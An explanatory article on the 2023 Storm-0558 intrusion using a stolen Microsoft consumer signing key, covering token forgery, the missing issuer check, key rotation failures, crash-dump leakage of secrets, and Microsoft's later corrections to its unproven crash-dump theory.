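# Microsoft's stolen signing key of 2023: the unproven crash-dump theory, the missing logs, and the lesson for AI model weights

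## What was stolen in 2023, and what could it do?

In May and June 2023, a hacking group read the email of 22 organisations that used Microsoft's cloud, including the US State and Commerce Departments. The group didn't need passwords because it had a signing key, a secret number Microsoft uses to sign login tokens so that its servers accept them as genuine. With the key, the group could make its own tokens. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558 and says it is based in China.

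Much of the public record comes from Microsoft's own posts and from the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, made up of federal officials and private-sector security specialists, questioned 20 organisations, including Microsoft. Microsoft created the key in 2016, and neither the company nor the Board could establish how or when Storm-0558 obtained it. In September 2023 Microsoft suggested that the key had leaked in a crash dump, a file of some or all of a program's memory, saved when the program crashes so that engineers can find the fault. Microsoft has since acknowledged that it found no crash dump containing the key.

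### Signing keys and access tokens

A person who logs in to a Microsoft service gives a password once, to a central system called an identity provider. The identity provider then issues an access token, a signed piece of data that the person's browser or mail program presents to other servers to prove who it acts for. The mail server never handles the password and relies only on the token.

Storm-0558 had the private half of a Microsoft signing key. A signing key has two halves, as Microsoft explains in its guidance on replacing keys. The identity provider keeps the private half secret and signs each token with it. It publishes the public half, which lets any application check a signature but not make one. Microsoft leaves the checking to the application that receives the token.

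Microsoft's tokens typically carry an RSA signature. To make one, the identity provider runs the token's text through a hash function, which turns it into a number *m* that changes if even one letter of the text changes. It then computes the signature *s* = *m*^*d* mod *n*, which is the remainder when *m*^*d* is divided by *n*. The number *d* is secret. The receiving server hashes the text itself and uses the public numbers *n* and *e* to compute *s*^*e* mod *n*. If the two results match, the signature is valid.

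For example, let *n* = 33, *e* = 3 and *d* = 7, and suppose the token hashes to 4. The signature is 4^7 mod 33 = 16. The server computes 16^3 mod 33 = 4, which matches the hash, so it accepts the token. If someone edits the token so that it hashes to 5, the old signature still gives 4 and the server rejects it. With *n* = 33, anybody can work out *d* from the factors 3 and 11, but real keys use an *n* of several hundred digits, which nobody has a practical way to factor.

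Anyone who has *d* can write a token with any user's name in it and sign it, and the signature will be identical to the one Microsoft would have produced. Changing the victim's password or requiring a second login step, such as a code on a phone, does not help, because the forger never logs in. The forger can also sign tokens on a private computer, so the customer's records show no token being issued, as the cloud security company Wiz pointed out in *Compromised Microsoft Key* in July 2023. A stolen token is a much smaller loss, because most Microsoft access tokens expire after 60 to 90 minutes by default, whereas someone with the key can make a new token whenever the last one expires.

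### A forged token, step by step

Microsoft has personal accounts, for consumer products such as Outlook.com, and enterprise accounts, which belong to an employer's or agency's directory in Azure Active Directory (now Entra). Each kind of account has its own signing keys, and the stolen 2016 key was a consumer key.

Ana, a hypothetical employee of a government agency, has a token that names her as the user, the agency's directory as the issuer and the mail service as the intended recipient. It also carries an expiry time. A short header identifies the key that signed the token, and the signature comes last. The mail server should make two checks. The signature check is the calculation above, and the issuer check determines whether this key is allowed to sign for this kind of account.

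The server can answer the second question because Microsoft lists an issuer beside each public key it publishes. In the sample list that Microsoft gives developers, two of the three keys have an issuer template that can be filled in with any organisation's identifier, and the third has the fixed identifier of the directory for personal accounts. A key with a fixed issuer is valid only for tokens that name exactly that issuer.

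| Token that reaches the mail server | Signature check | Issuer check | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's real token, with Microsoft's enterprise signature | Passes | Passes | Mailbox opens |
| Ana's real token, after someone without a key changes the name to Ben | Fails | Passes | Server refuses |
| Forged token for Ana at her agency, with a signature from the stolen consumer key | Passes | Fails | Server refuses |
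| Forged token for a personal account, with a signature from the stolen consumer key | Passes | Passes | Mailbox opens |

The last row shows the damage the key could do by itself. Both checks work correctly there, but the intruder still gets in because the key is valid for personal accounts. In the third row, only the issuer check could stop the intruder, and Microsoft's enterprise mail system did not make that check in 2023.

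### Why a consumer key opened enterprise mail

In September 2018, Microsoft introduced a common endpoint because customers wanted applications that would accept both consumer and enterprise accounts, according to its *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023). The endpoint was a single web address listing the public keys of both systems. Microsoft updated its documentation to specify which keys were for which accounts. The software library it supplied to developers checked signatures, but Microsoft did not extend it to check issuers.

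The mail system moved to the common endpoint in 2022. Its developers assumed that the library fully validated tokens, so they added no issuer check. From then on, the system would accept a request for enterprise email with a token signed by a consumer key.

Microsoft attributes this to a wrong assumption by its mail developers. The Board mainly blames the library, which Microsoft "had not adequately updated" to distinguish the two types of key. The accounts are compatible, and in both, the people who wrote the library and the people who misread it worked for Microsoft. The misreading is somewhat understandable, because the issuer field in the key list is Microsoft's own extension to OpenID, the industry standard for this kind of login. Wiz feared that many outside developers had missed it too. Microsoft added the check to its official development kit on 12 July 2023, the day after it first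 disclosed the intrusion.

If the mail system became vulnerable only in 2022, a thief who already had the key could not have used it this way on enterprise mail before then. Microsoft told the Board that it did not know when Storm-0558 discovered the flaw, but guessed that the group found it by trial and error.

### Why a key from 2016 still worked in 2023

Providers limit the harm from a stolen signing key by periodically introducing new keys and withdrawing the old ones, so that servers stop accepting them. Microsoft had automated this rotation for enterprise keys, but its consumer system was more than 20 years old, and staff still rotated those keys by hand, infrequently. Microsoft intended to move the consumer system to the automated process but had not done so by 2023.

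Microsoft planned to retire the 2016 key in March 2021, but it told the Board that unforeseen difficulties in hardening the consumer key systems delayed the removal. The public key's certificate, which Wiz recovered from archived copies of Microsoft's key list, was valid from 5 April 2016 to 4 April 2021, so the planned retirement fell just before it expired. Also in 2021, after a major cloud outage that it linked to the manual rotation process, Microsoft stopped rotating consumer keys altogether. It had no automatic alerts to tell staff how old the active keys were.

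Stopping key rotation after an outage was understandable, because a provider that withdraws a key too early locks out everyone whose token depends on it. Microsoft's *Notification* describes such an outage in March 2021, when an automated system removed a key that engineers had marked for retention and users got login errors in Teams, Exchange and other services. This may well not be the outage that ended consumer key rotation, which the Board does not name but associates with manual work. But Microsoft set no date for resuming rotation and had no alarm for old keys, so the 2016 key stayed valid for as long as nobody checked.

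Microsoft's posts call the key "inactive", which can mislead. Microsoft had stopped signing with it, but its public half was still on the list, and servers kept accepting its signatures more than two years after the certificate expired.

### The intrusion

In an analysis published that July, Microsoft (2023) described how Storm-0558 used a forged token to enter Outlook Web Access, the browser version of Microsoft's mail. From there the group called an internal interface that issues tokens for Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted mail service. A design flaw let it keep renewing its access by exchanging a token it had already received from this interface for a new one. Its scripts then downloaded messages, attachments and whole conversations, and could route the traffic through proxy servers to hide its origin.

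Microsoft dates the start of the intrusion to 15 May 2023, though the Board heard that it may have been earlier. Logs, the records a computer system writes of events such as sign-ins, were kept for 30 days as standard. Investigators who began in mid-June therefore had logs going back only to about the middle of May.

The State Department noticed odd activity in its mail systems on 15 June. The next day, one of its custom detection rules set off several alerts, and the department told Microsoft. Microsoft at first thought the group was stealing genuine tokens from infected devices. Acting on that advice, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent two days collecting as many of the victims' devices as it could, but this produced no leads. Microsoft's analysts then found that the mail system's login data matched no tokens in the identity system's logs. They suspected a stolen enterprise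 key, then worked out that the signatures came from a consumer key.

The Board dates that recognition to about 26 June but reports that Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June. By these dates, Microsoft disabled the key two days before it understood that anyone was misusing it, and the Board does not explain the order. Microsoft gives a different sequence. It closed the renewal flaw on 26 June, stopped Outlook Web Access from accepting tokens signed with the key on 27 June, finished replacing the key on 29 June, and blocked the key for the affected consumer customers on 3 July. The archived lists that Wiz examined show that the key was replaced between 27 June and 5 July, which fits Microsoft's version better. The Board may have meant an earlier, partial step.

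Recognising the key made the rest of the investigation easier. Microsoft no longer signed anything with it, so every token with that signature was the intruder's. The company counted victims by searching for those tokens, which is a good method for activity recorded in its own logs. After Microsoft blocked the key, it saw Storm-0558 turn to phishing (deceptive messages meant to obtain login details) to try to get back into the same mailboxes.

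The group broke into 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. Microsoft's first estimate, in July 2023, was about 25 organisations. The organisations included the two departments, the House of Representatives, three think tanks and, outside the United States, four government bodies, three companies and four educational institutions. The people whose mail the group opened included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo; R. Nicholas Burns, the ambassador to China; Daniel Kritenbrink, the State Department's senior official for East Asia; and Congressman Don Bacon, a member of the House Taiwan Caucus.

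Storm-0558 had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. It took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Several of the first accounts the department identified belonged to staff preparing Secretary of State Antony Blinken's visit to Beijing that June. The group got into six more accounts between 21 and 24 June, after the investigation had begun.

These numbers are small for a key that, with the mail flaw, gave access to practically any Exchange Online mailbox in the world. Microsoft says the group held back on purpose, weighing what it wanted to read against the chance of detection. The Board adds that the group prioritized valuable and urgent targets.

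### Storm-0558

The group has been active since about 2000. In 2023 Microsoft assessed with moderate confidence that it was based in China, partly because it worked Monday to Friday, 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. Chinese time. Microsoft had high confidence that it was a distinct group, despite small overlaps with other Chinese groups. It usually targeted American and European diplomatic, economic and legislative bodies, along with people connected to Taiwan or to the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people of western China. Microsoft has called it Antique Typhoon since August 2024.

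Google's threat analysts told the Board that they could link at least one entity tied to Storm-0558 to the group behind Operation Aurora, a 2009 campaign against Google and dozens of other companies. They could also link that entity to the 2011 theft of secrets from RSA, whose SecurID devices generate login codes. The Aurora intruders had looked for the source code of login systems, the engineers who wrote it and the places where companies kept the keys for login cookies. This history makes a deliberate search for a key like the 2016 one more plausible than a lucky find, though it doesn't prove how that key was lost.

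### What else could the key have opened?

Microsoft said in July 2023 that it knew of only two services affected by the forged tokens, Outlook.com and Exchange Online. Researchers at Wiz investigated where else the key would have worked. They found the 2016 key in archived copies of Microsoft's public lists and confirmed the match by its thumbprint, a short identifying code that Microsoft had published. They then worked out which kinds of application relied on a list that included the key.

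| Accounts that the application accepts | Could a token from the 2016 key get in? |
|---|---|
| Personal accounts only | Yes, as any user |
| Personal and enterprise accounts | Yes, as any personal user; as an enterprise user only if the application skipped the issuer check |
| Enterprise accounts from any organisation | Only if the developers had pointed the application at the common key list by mistake |
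| Enterprise accounts from one organisation | No |

This applied only to applications that used version 2.0 of Microsoft's login protocol, because those on version 1.0 did not use this key. Even so, the first two rows included SharePoint, Teams and OneDrive, as well as other companies' sites with a "login with Microsoft" button. Wiz estimated that millions of applications were potentially vulnerable. It also warned that revoking the key would not remove any other ways back in that an intruder had already created inside an application, and that an application with its own old copy of the key list would go on accepting forged tokens until someone refreshed the copy.

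Microsoft replied in a statement to CRN (*Microsoft Cloud Breach*) that it had "not observed those outcomes in the wild". This does not contradict Wiz, which had argued about what the key made possible and had thanked Microsoft for help with the technical details. The Board later took much the same position as Wiz. It reported that Microsoft was confident, based on log analysis and on tracking the group, that the intrusion reached only Exchange Online, but added that Storm-0558 could have used the key on other Microsoft applications.

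That confidence is better supported for Microsoft's own applications than for other companies'. Microsoft could search its own logs for tokens signed with the key. An outside company's application checks tokens on that company's servers, so a forged one would appear only in that company's logs. Wiz found that in most cases those logs recorded neither the token nor the key that had signed it.

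## How can a key held in memory end up in a crash dump?

Microsoft signs tokens in its signing environment, a set of isolated production systems. A crash dump can carry a secret out of such an environment without an intruder, because engineers routinely move dumps to other systems to study them. Researchers have written about this risk for more than 20 years, and it applies to any software that handles secrets. The risk alone does not show that Microsoft's key leaked this way.

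### From crash to file

A program that signs tokens has to compute *m*^*d* mod *n*, and an ordinary processor can do that only if *d*, the private exponent, is in readable form. An operator can encrypt the key on disk and on the network, but the program must decrypt it before it can sign anything. A busy signing service then usually leaves the decrypted key in memory, since the next request may arrive a moment later.

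Suppose such a service has a fault in some unrelated part, perhaps in the code that reads incoming requests, and tries to use a memory address it has no right to. The operating system stops it, which Linux does by sending a signal to the running program, or process. For certain signals, according to Linux man-pages' *core(5)*, the default response is to end the process and write an image of its memory to a file called a core dump. Engineers open the file in a debugger to see which function was running when the program failed and what values it was using.

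A crash dump often leaves the machine where it was made. Linux can pass the dump straight to a collecting program, which runs with the machine's highest privileges. Systems that use systemd, which manages services on many Linux computers, typically compress each dump and store it in a common directory. Crash-reporting tools then send the data to a central database, where developers can compare many failures. The people who read the dump there may not be people the organisation would trust with the key.

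Broadwell, Harren and Sastry (2003), in *Scrash*, deliberately crashed an SSH client, a program for logging in to remote computers, and found the password, "abracadabra", in the dump as readable text between bytes of program data. They worried most about the central databases, which would become popular targets if people knew that they contained secrets. They also noted that Microsoft's crash tool at the time, Dr. Watson, saved its reports in a directory that every user of the computer could read.

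### How much memory the dump holds

When a process fails, the operating system can copy that process's memory to a crash dump. When the operating system itself fails, it can copy the memory of the whole machine. Windows offers several sizes of both kinds of dump. The options for process dumps in Microsoft's *MINIDUMP_TYPE enumeration (minidumpapiset.h)* go up to "all accessible memory in the process", and Microsoft's *Varieties of Kernel-Mode Dump Files* lists five settings for the whole machine. The table applies to a signing service that runs as an ordinary program and holds its key in software. In the table, "stack" means the part of memory where running functions keep their current working values.

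| Dump | What the operating system copies | Would the key be in it? |
|---|---|---|
| Windows process dump, stack trace only | The chain of functions that was running | Very unlikely |
| Windows process dump with stacks | The working values of those functions | Possibly, if one of them had handled the key |
| Windows process dump, full memory | All memory the process could access | Yes |
| Linux process dump, default settings | The process's working memory, without the contents of files mapped into it | Yes, unless the program excluded it |
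| Windows machine dump, small | 64 KB of information about the failure | Very unlikely |
| Windows machine dump, kernel | The operating system's memory, typically without that of ordinary programs | Typically not |
| Windows machine dump, complete | The operating system's memory and some memory of ordinary programs | Possibly |

Linux can also save the whole machine's memory. After a failure, its kdump mechanism starts a second, small copy of the operating system, which writes out the memory the failed copy was using.

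Even a small process dump can contain secrets. *Desensitization* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a program that loads a user's password into a variable on the stack and then crashes. Crash-reporting systems include at least the whole stack, so the developers receive the password even though they don't receive most of the program's memory.

The dumps least likely to contain a key are also the least useful to engineers. Microsoft cautions that analysis of a small machine dump may miss errors that the running thread did not directly cause. For a complete dump, Microsoft's *Generate a kernel or complete crash dump* explains that Windows writes the contents of physical memory to a file on disk, which can take a long time with more than 2 GB of memory and prolong an outage. Microsoft recommends making such a dump only when a support engineer asks for one. An unexplained, intermittent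 fault is a likely reason to ask, so the hardest faults tend to produce the dumps most likely to contain a key.

### Excluding the key

On Linux, a program can mark a region of its memory to be left out of core dumps. An administrator can also choose which broad types of memory a dump includes, or set the maximum dump size to zero. However, Linux does not enforce the size limit when it passes dumps to a collecting program, so what gets saved then depends on that program.

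Marking a region of memory protects only the copy of the key inside it. Signing code passes the key to mathematical routines, which may make working copies elsewhere, and each copy needs the same protection. Broadwell and colleagues designed Scrash for this problem. The programmer labels some variables as sensitive, and the tool searches the source code for every other variable their contents might flow into. It moves all these variables into a separate region of memory. After a crash, a cleaning program overwrites that region in the dump.

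In the SSH test, the cleaned dump no longer contained the password. Broadwell and colleagues had labelled as sensitive everything the client read, including all keyboard input, and the tracing spread the label to 59% of the client's stack variables. Transferring a 100 MB file took 6% longer, and the slowdown was 22% in a test meant to show the worst case.

The tool could not rewrite the precompiled libraries that programs rely on, and a library routine that copies a password can leave pieces of it on the ordinary stack, outside the protected region. Broadwell and colleagues suggested recompiling the libraries with the same tool but did not do it. This gap matters more for a signing key than for a password, because programmers rarely write their own cryptography and the key goes through a library each time the service signs something.

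The exclusion flag also applies only to dumps of the process. A different mechanism produces dumps of the whole machine, and the flag has no effect on it.

### Wiping the key after use

A program can overwrite a secret with zeros once it has finished with it. But a service that signs tokens all day keeps needing its key, so the main copy has to stay in memory. Wiping can remove only the temporary copies that the mathematical routines leave behind.

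Even temporary copies of the key often survive, because compilers can remove the code that erases them. A compiler translates source code into machine instructions and drops any step that cannot affect the program's result. Writing zeros over a key just before releasing the memory looks like such a step because nothing reads the zeros afterwards. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University warns C programmers about this and notes that the C standard allows compilers to do it.

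*Dead Store Elimination (Still) Considered Harmful* (Yang, Johannesmeyer and colleagues, 2017) examined 11 well-known open-source security projects. Four used wiping methods that could fail, another four did not apply their wiping function consistently, and only three did both properly. Failed wipes were part of the reason a flaw in OpenSSH, widely used software for remote logins, let a malicious server read a user's private keys. The developers fixed the flaw in January 2016.

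Reliable ways to wipe memory existed in 2017. Windows, for example, has a wiping function that Microsoft's compiler never removes. But programmers have to know that they need it. For *We just did not have that on the embedded system* (2025), researchers interviewed teams from competitions in securing small devices. They asked teams whose compilers had removed some of the memory wipes from their designs whether they knew that compilers could do this.

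Password managers are a good test of wiping secrets from memory, because they exist to protect secrets. In *Keep your memory dump shut*, Chatzoglou, Kampourakis and colleagues (2024) tested 12 desktop managers and 12 browser plugins in January 2024. They dumped each program's memory in up to six situations, such as typing the master password that unlocks all the others or locking the program, and searched the dumps for readable passwords.

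Only three desktop password managers and two plugins left no readable password in any situation. Half of the desktop managers left the master password readable after the user typed it, and three still did after the user locked the program. One dump contained 24 copies of a single newly saved password.

Chatzoglou and colleagues made these dumps on purpose, so their results show what a full dump would have contained if the program had crashed at that moment, but not how often real crashes leak secrets. Several makers of the managers replied that an attacker who can dump memory must already control the computer. Chatzoglou and colleagues disputed this because dumping the memory of all but one of the desktop managers required no special privileges. The makers' reply is weaker still for crash dumps, because a crash report leaves the computer by design, and someone who steals it from the developers'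 database needs no access to the computer that crashed.

### Redacting the dump

Redaction removes secrets from a dump after the crash. In September 2023, Microsoft hypothesized that a race condition (a fault that depends on the timing of separate operations) had caused this step to fail, leaving the key in the dump. Redaction can also happen too late. Scrash's cleaner ran after the operating system had written the dump to disk, so the full version was there for a while. Broadwell and colleagues suggested building the cleaning into the operating system so that it would always happen before the dump was written.

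Most redaction works by finding secrets and deleting them, so someone has to specify what a secret looks like. Ding and colleagues found that labelling sensitive data by hand was slow and error-prone, and impossible when the source code wasn't available. Searching for patterns could find web addresses and email accounts but not data in a program's own format. Their tool instead keeps what engineers commonly need, mainly memory addresses, the program's records of its memory use and traces of common attacks, and replaces everything else with zeros.

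Researchers tested the redaction tool on 13,390 crash reports from 86 known bugs and simulated attacks, in programs that included the Firefox browser and the PHP language interpreter. On average, it removed 80.9% of the non-zero bytes from core dumps and 49.0% from the smaller minidumps. Firefox's crash-analysis system still sorted an original report and its redacted version into the same group.

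This rule should remove most of a random key. On a 64-bit computer, an address is an 8-byte number. If a program uses 1 GB of memory, only about one in 17 billion possible 8-byte values points into it, so the tool would very rarely mistake a piece of a key for an address. But Ding and colleagues counted the bytes removed and did not plant keys to see whether any survived. The rules that preserve traces of attacks could also keep data that only resembles an attacker's code.

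Heavy redaction can also make a dump useless for debugging. Briola and Mariani (2024) warned that developers may no longer be able to reproduce the original fault from failure data altered by privacy-preserving techniques. An engineer who cannot find a bug in a redacted dump has a reason to ask for a fuller one.

Crash reports also contain more than memory. *Crashing Privacy* (Satvat and Saxena, 2018) searched about 2.5 million reports that a major browser's maker had collected over six years and published. The maker had deleted the fields for email addresses and logins, but the reports still contained 621 passwords and 21,298 session or token identifiers, which can let someone into an account without a password. These were in the web addresses users had been visiting and in the comments they had typed, for example when a user gave support staff a password in the hope of getting help.

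That is about one password for every 4,000 reports. Satvat did not search the memory images, so the rate cannot be applied to signing keys. The result does show the weakness of redacting by category, because the maker removed the fields that obviously held private data but left passwords in others.

### Why scanning memory is harder than scanning source code

If the earlier safeguards fail, an organisation can still scan dumps for secrets before they leave a protected environment. Credential scanning works fairly well on source code because secrets there are usually labelled. Programmers tend to put a word like "password" next to a password, and a private key saved as text normally begins with a standard header. Satvat found passwords by searching for such labels.

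A running program may hold a key in memory as a bare binary number with no label. The program finds it through an address stored elsewhere in memory. To a scanner without a map of that program's memory, the key is a short run of random-looking bytes among many others.

The key material can also be very small. The public number *n* in an RSA key is the product of two secret prime numbers. In a 2048-bit key, each prime takes up 128 bytes, or about one part in eight million of a 1 GB dump. One prime is enough to rebuild the whole key, because dividing *n* by it gives the other.

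With the toy key from earlier, *n* = 33 and *e* = 3, a thief who learns the prime 3 can divide 33 by it to get the other prime, 11. The thief can then work out that the secret number *d* is 7, because 3 × 7 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. A redaction tool that removes *d* and one prime but misses the other therefore does not protect the key. The sizes given here are for 2048-bit RSA keys in general and were not measured from the 2016 key.

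A scanner can look for randomness, since keys don't contain the repetition that program data tends to have. But compressed images and encrypted network traffic look random too. A scanner that wrongly flagged one in a thousand of those 128-byte blocks would raise about 8,400 false alarms for a 1 GB dump. Nobody can check that many by hand for every crash, so a team will be tempted to make the scanner less sensitive.

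Scanning works better when the defender knows the software. *Bridging the Semantic Gap in Virtual Machine Introspection and Forensic Memory Analysis* (2025) describes work by Fellicious and colleagues (2022), who trained a classifier on memory from OpenSSH. It caught 99.62% of the slices of memory that held keys and took about 0.4 seconds on average for each process's memory. Catching so many meant allowing more false alarms, so a further step had to separate the real keys from the rest. The result applies only to OpenSSH. An organisation would need comparable training data for its own signing software, and might need to renew it when that software changed.

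A defender who knows which key to look for can search a dump for its exact bytes. The scanner then needs the key, or at least a fingerprint of it, and a copy of the key in the scanner is one more place it could leak from. The search can still miss the key if it looks for the bytes in the wrong order, because many processors store the lowest byte of a number first, while key files usually put the highest byte first. The scanner also has to unpack a compressed dump before searching it.

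### Why no log records the copy

Organisations that protect keys carefully usually log access to them. A crash dump bypasses that log because it copies memory at a different level of the system. Suppose a signing service on Linux starts at 9:00 and fetches its key from a central key store. The store records which service requested a key, which key it received and when.

At 14:00 the service crashes, and the operating system copies the service's memory to a file. It doesn't access the key store, because the key is already in that memory. It has no information about which bytes are a key. If the machine uses systemd, its list of dumps shows the date and time, the process and user IDs, the signal that caused the dump and the program's path. At 15:00 an engineer copies the file to another network. If anyone logs that transfer, the record shows the file's name and size.

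Windows has the same gap. According to Microsoft's *MiniDumpWriteDump function (minidumpapiset.h)*, whatever writes a process dump needs permission to read that process's memory. No separate check applies to a key in that memory. The key store's log for the whole day would therefore contain only the legitimate request at 9:00.

This is a logging blind spot, a way of copying a secret that leaves no lasting record in the logs meant to show access to it. On Linux, an administrator can also use a debugging tool to dump a running process without a crash, and the key store would not record that either. The same gap exists for anything else a program has in memory, from customer records to AI model weights.

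An organisation can treat every dump from a signing system as if it contained the key, and record who created, moved and opened it. Those records are useful only if they last as long as servers accept the key's signatures, because an intruder could use a key from an old dump throughout that time. For the 2016 key, that was about seven years. A hardware security module addresses the problem earlier by keeping the key in a separate device, outside the server's ordinary memory.

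The key store's log will have the same entries whether or not a crash dump carried the key out, so an investigator searching it years later can't tell which happened without records of the dumps.

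## Did the Microsoft key leave in a crash dump?

Nobody has shown that it did, although Microsoft still believes that the key got out in a similar way.

### The account of 6 September 2023

In its post of 6 September 2023, Microsoft had to explain how a key left a network designed to contain it. Company policy prohibited key material from leaving the production network, which includes the signing environment. Employees there work from dedicated accounts on secured computers and cannot use email, video calls or the web. The corporate network allows all of these, so an employee on it can let an intruder in by opening a malicious message.

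According to the post, a system that signed tokens for consumer accounts crashed in April 2021 and produced a dump of the failed process. Redaction should have kept the key out of the dump, but a race condition let it in, and Microsoft's systems did not detect it. Microsoft then moved the dump to the debugging environment on its corporate network, which it described as consistent with its standard process. Credential scanning there also missed the key. At some point after April 2021, Storm-0558 took over the corporate account of a Microsoft engineer who had access to the debugging environment. Microsoft thought the group had most probably taken the key from there.

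Microsoft wrote nearly all of this as established fact, saying its investigation had "found" the crash and "found" that the dump had moved. It admitted doubt only about the theft itself, because its log retention policies meant that it had no logs with specific evidence of the exfiltration. The Stack, a technology news site, later pointed out that this caveat would lead readers to conclude that Microsoft had proof of the dump but not of the theft, when it had proof of neither.

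In the post, Microsoft also said in brackets that it had corrected the race condition, the failure to detect the key and the failure of credential scanning. Some press reports repeated the account without the caveat, including ITPro's *Microsoft reveals 2021 crash dump led to US State Department hacks*.

### The corrections of March 2024

On 12 March 2024, Microsoft added a note at the top of the same web page with four corrections:

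- It had not found a crash dump containing the key.
- The race condition did not affect whether the key could be in a dump. It affected whether a dump could leave the signing environment.
- By calling the move "consistent with" standard process, Microsoft had meant that its rules did not prohibit moving dumps at the time, so the move could have happened. Its rules now prohibit it.
- Its investigations had revealed limits in credential scanning, which it would address as it discovered them.

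The table sets these beside the original claims.

| Link in the chain | What Microsoft claimed in September 2023 | What it corrected in March 2024 | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | A consumer signing system crashed in April 2021 and left a dump | Nothing | Microsoft's statement only |
| Key in the dump | A race condition let the key into the dump | Microsoft has found no dump containing the key, and the race condition did not affect whether the key was there | None |
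| No detection | Microsoft's systems and credential scanning missed the key; both faults corrected | Credential scanning has limits that Microsoft is still discovering | Scanning could have missed a key, but nothing shows that there was one to miss |
| Move to the debugging environment | Someone moved the dump there under the standard process | The rules did not forbid the move, so it could have happened | No record of the move |
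| Engineer's account | Storm-0558 took over an account with access to the debugging environment | Nothing | Microsoft described the takeover to the Board in some detail; the account's access rests on Microsoft's statement |
| Theft | The group most probably took the key from the dump | The "leading hypothesis" is now that operational errors let key material out and the group reached it in a debugging environment | No logs |

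The missing dump matters most because every later step in the chain depends on it. Microsoft played this down in the note, where it summarised its earlier claim as saying that the intrusion "may have resulted from a crash dump". In September it had written that the key "was leaked to the corporate environment in the crash dump".

The change to the race-condition claim removes the only reason Microsoft had given for the key being in the file. In the September version, redaction normally worked but failed once because of a rare accident of timing. Without that accident, redaction may never have removed this key, in which case any full dump of the signing process could have contained it. It is also possible that redaction worked and no dump ever contained the key. Microsoft has endorsed neither explanation.

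Microsoft did not explain why a race condition would matter if the rules already allowed the dump to be moved. An automatic check may have held back certain dumps, and the race condition may have let one through, while staff were free to move the rest, but this is only a guess.

The theory also requires that the signing system still had the key in memory when it crashed in April 2021. Microsoft had meant to retire the key the month before, so by its own account the theft depended partly on a missed deadline. Neither Microsoft's post nor the Board's report gives the date Microsoft stopped signing with the key, and a server is less likely to keep a key loaded once it no longer uses it.

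The Cyber Safety Review Board gives a different date. It writes that Microsoft "had only theorized that such a scenario was technically feasible in the 2016 timeframe", but does not explain the phrase. It may mean that Microsoft checked how dumps worked when it created the key and found that one could have contained it, or it may be a loose reference to the 2016 key. If Microsoft tested the idea only against its 2016 systems, the result is weak evidence about a crash in 2021, because redaction and the handling of dumps could have changed in between. If a dump left in 2016 instead, it would have had to stay in the debugging environment until 2021 for the rest of the theory to hold.

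### The 2021 intrusion through Affirmed Networks

The takeover of the engineer's account is the best-supported step in the theory. Microsoft announced on 26 March 2020 that it would buy Affirmed Networks, a 5G mobile technology company, and completed the deal on 23 April. It told the Board it believes Storm-0558 had by then broken into the device of an Affirmed engineer, whom the group had picked for expertise in 5G and advanced networking.

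After the purchase, Microsoft gave the engineer a corporate login, which the engineer used on the compromised device. Storm-0558 captured a token there and reused it, so Microsoft's systems accepted the group as the engineer. This was ordinary token theft that needed no signing key. Microsoft dates the intrusion into its corporate network to between April and August 2021. If the group controlled the device throughout, it had done so for about a year before the intrusion began.

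Once inside, the group opened various documents in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service. Microsoft assessed that the group was looking for information about identity systems and the management of Azure, the company's cloud platform. Microsoft also believes the group reached sensitive authentication and identity data.

Microsoft could search an acquired company's systems for signs of intruders, depending on the risk and the terms of the deal, and its auditors could follow up. But it did not detect the compromised device before letting it connect. In June 2024, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, conceded an "inadequacy" in these checks and said that a new senior security officer would deal only with acquired companies, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *A Cascade of Security Failures* (2024), the record of a hearing that month.

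Microsoft told the Board that it connects this intrusion to the key because it knows of no other time Storm-0558 got into its network. The Board notes that Microsoft produced no specific evidence of a connection.

The inference is reasonable, because the same group was inside the company two years before it used the key and was looking for material about logins. But the group has been active since about 2000 and could have got in at another time without anyone noticing. Microsoft missed the compromised device in 2020, and it learned of the 2023 intrusion from the State Department.

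The engineer's access is also odd. Affirmed Networks had no obvious connection to consumer logins, yet Microsoft says the engineer's account had access to the environment that held a crash dump from the consumer signing system. The engineer may have changed jobs. If not, many other Microsoft employees probably had the same access, and an intruder who wanted such a dump could have used any of their accounts.

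Even if the 2021 intrusion helped Storm-0558, the key may not have come from a crash dump. The group could have learned from the documents how Microsoft's login systems worked, which would have been useful if it got the key elsewhere. The key could also have been in some other file on the corporate network.

### The 46 hypotheses

Once Microsoft recognised that someone was forging tokens with its key, it gave the incident its highest urgency rating and assembled staff from its incident response, threat intelligence and security teams to list the ways the key could have got out. They produced 46 hypotheses, according to the Board. One was that Storm-0558 had a quantum computer able to break public-key cryptography, and another that an insider had stolen the key while Microsoft was creating it.

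Microsoft gave each hypothesis to a team, which had to try to prove how the theft had happened, that it could no longer happen in the same way, and that Microsoft would detect it if it happened today.

This was a sensible way to work without a known cause. For the crash-dump hypothesis, for example, Microsoft can forbid staff to move dumps out of production and can plant a dummy key in a test dump to see whether its scanners raise an alarm, without knowing whether a real dump ever contained the real key. But closing 46 routes does not protect against one that nobody thought of. Proving how the theft happened also requires evidence from the time, and nine months later Microsoft told the Board that the work was still going on.

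Outsiders can judge some of the hypotheses by what Storm-0558 did after it lost the key. Its behaviour makes it very unlikely that the group used a quantum computer to get the key. Someone with a suitable quantum computer could calculate the secret half of a signing key from the public half, so the secret half would not need to leave Microsoft. But Microsoft publishes the public halves of its newer keys too, so a group with that ability could have calculated another consumer key and kept reading personal mailboxes. Instead, Microsoft saw Storm-0558 try to make new tokens, fail, and turn to phishing.

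The same behaviour suggests that the group had no continuing access to Microsoft's current keys. It fits better with the group having a single old copy of one key. A forgotten crash dump is one kind of old copy, but there are others. The group may have stolen other keys at the same time, but Microsoft would have made those copies useless when it replaced its other consumer and enterprise signing keys during the clean-up. The Board lists the theft of further keys or sensitive data as an unresolved possibility.

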